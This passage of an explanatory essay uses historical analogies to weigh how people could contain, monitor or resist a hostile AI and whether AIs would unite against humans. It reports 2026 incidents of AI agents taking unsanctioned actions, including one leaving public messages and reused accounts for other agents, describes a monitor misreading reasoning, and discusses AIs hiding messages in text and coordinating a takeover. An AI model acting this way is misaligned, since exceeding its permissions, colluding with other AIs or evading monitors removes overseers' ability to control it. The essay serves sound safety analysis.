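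AI companies were meanwhile trying to influence the people who would have to approve any limits. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favor safety rules. After the American midterm elections in November, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and those favoring safety rules had done well, but that AI as an issue decided few races.

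As in the early ozone fight, companies paid to delay rules and the industry then split. Anthropic's reasons could be as mixed as DuPont's. In its assessment of the four incidents, the company says it supports a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing AI development, which it believes would give safety research time to keep up. But a company with one of the leading models might also benefit if everyone slowed down together.

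Chesterman writes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals, as Philip Morris did with tobacco. The tobacco treaty's negotiators could eventually treat the companies as opponents and limit their access to officials. Governments that want to regulate AI would find that harder, because they rely on the same companies for technical knowledge and, increasingly, for military technology.

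### While a hostile AI is weak or confined

If an AI with plans of its own appears, it might at first resemble a spy more than an army. In 1944 British intelligence put Kim Philby, who had been a Soviet agent for about ten years, in charge of its section working against Soviet espionage. From 1949 he represented his service in Washington, where American officials shared secrets with him. Philby could not have defeated Britain on his own, but his employers gave him access because he was good at his job. After two fellow spies fled to Moscow in 1951, the Americans insisted that he leave. The affair damaged trust between the allies, and Philby escaped to Moscow only in 1963.

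An AI that does safety research or monitors other AI systems could be in a similar position. People would value its work, and its developer would lose money by withdrawing it. Like the Soviet officials who concealed the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk, the developer might prefer that nobody else found out about a problem.

People have some advantages over an AI at this stage that they didn't have over Philby. They can read the AI's records, rerun it from any point and change what it sees. But even a willing developer with complete records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

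Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behavior. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated, a mistake that can happen without any intent to conceal.

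These tests are better evidence about containment than cases of human spies, because they involve AI systems. They are weaker evidence about an AI that tries to deceive its monitors. For that, cases of terrorists, spies and secret weapons programs are still useful, because they show what people inside or outside an organization do when they know someone is looking for them.

The coalition also needs less unity at this stage. If the AI runs only in one company's buildings, that company or its government can shut it down without asking anyone. Other countries most need prompt and honest information, so that they can check their own systems for the same fault. Aralsk is a discouraging precedent, but it is encouraging that Britain disclosed the incident a week after AISI discovered it.

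### When the AI is strong and at large

Cooperation on ozone and smallpox is weak evidence about an open conflict with a strong AI. The wars against Qin, Napoleon and Germany are better precedents, but only if unity could change the result.

The record of human coalitions matters most when an AI is about as strong as all its opponents together. With invented numbers, humanity might beat such an AI 60 percent of the time if united and 15 percent if divided, so unity adds 45 percentage points. Against a very weak AI, humanity might win 99 percent of the time if united and 95 percent if divided, a gain of 4 points. Against an overwhelmingly strong one, it might win 2 percent of the time if united and 1 percent if divided. How long an AI would stay in the middle range depends on how fast it was improving.

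The record on timing is discouraging. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States took almost four years after the annexation of Austria to form a full coalition, and they had room to retreat during that time. The record on unity once the danger is obvious is more encouraging, since the same coalition survived the discovery of the Katyn massacre, Soviet suspicions and several German offers.

Even in the middle range, each case should count for less than it appears to. Suppose a human conqueror has only a 50 percent chance of being similar enough to an AI for the case to be relevant, and that an irrelevant case would have turned out the same way whatever humanity could do. A coalition's success then raises a 50 percent estimate to about 64 percent instead of 78.

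### Whether AIs would unite against people

The critics' case is stronger if the AIs act together. For example, Christiano's worry about 99 divided human groups depends on AIs coordinating better than the humans do.

Copies of a single model may cooperate easily because they have the same goals. Some alignment researchers argue that AIs with different goals would also cooperate. They could exchange far more information with each other than with people, including messages hidden in ordinary text. If they could inspect each other's code, each might check whether another's promise was sincere. They could also build a new AI together, with goals that were a compromise between their own, and give it control of all their resources. That would solve the commitment problem that makes human alliances fragile.

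AIs might cooperate against people and fight each other only afterward. Human history offers a rough parallel. In 1900, eight powers sent troops to China to suppress the Boxer uprising, and the following year they forced China to pay an enormous indemnity. In 1904 two of the eight, Russia and Japan, went to war with each other over Manchuria and Korea. Their conflict came too late to help China, and much of the fighting took place on Chinese soil.

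A weaker party can sometimes exploit a rivalry. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to respect the independence of its central region, partly because each wanted a buffer against the other. Siam gave up much territory to both, but unlike its neighbors it never became a colony. The comparison is hopeful only if rival AIs would have some reason to leave people independent.

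People could also recruit informers among the AIs. An AI that expects little from its fellow conspirators might do better by exposing them, much as a company in a price-fixing cartel can gain by confessing first. Laws and institutions can make people's promises to an informer more believable, whereas AIs planning a takeover would have to trust partners who were already lying to everyone else. One company or government could make such a promise without all of humanity agreeing to it.

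Conspiracy is then a weakest-link problem for the AIs, because a single informer can expose the plot. Suppose ten AI systems are plotting and each independently has a 10 percent chance of informing. The chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. If people believe a true report only half the time, the chance that they learn of the plot falls to about 40 percent. If, in addition, all ten are copies of one model and would make the same choice, it falls to 5 percent.

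People's ability to judge reports is therefore an important limit on this plan. An informer could show them copied files or secret messages, which would be fairly easy to check. But a very capable AI might frame an honest system, or give a technical warning that no human could evaluate. People might also offer too little, especially if an AI wanted a large share of everything.

The 2026 incidents provide a little evidence about coordination between AIs. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four cases, but each run involved one agent working alone. In the British case, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. No human had told them to work together. However, they all had the same task, and one model was responsible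 for almost all the unsanctioned actions, so the case provides little evidence about AIs with conflicting goals.

If AIs from different developers are less likely to conspire, that is a reason to want several developers. But each additional developer is another place where a dangerous AI could appear, so this safeguard for the later stages would make prevention harder.
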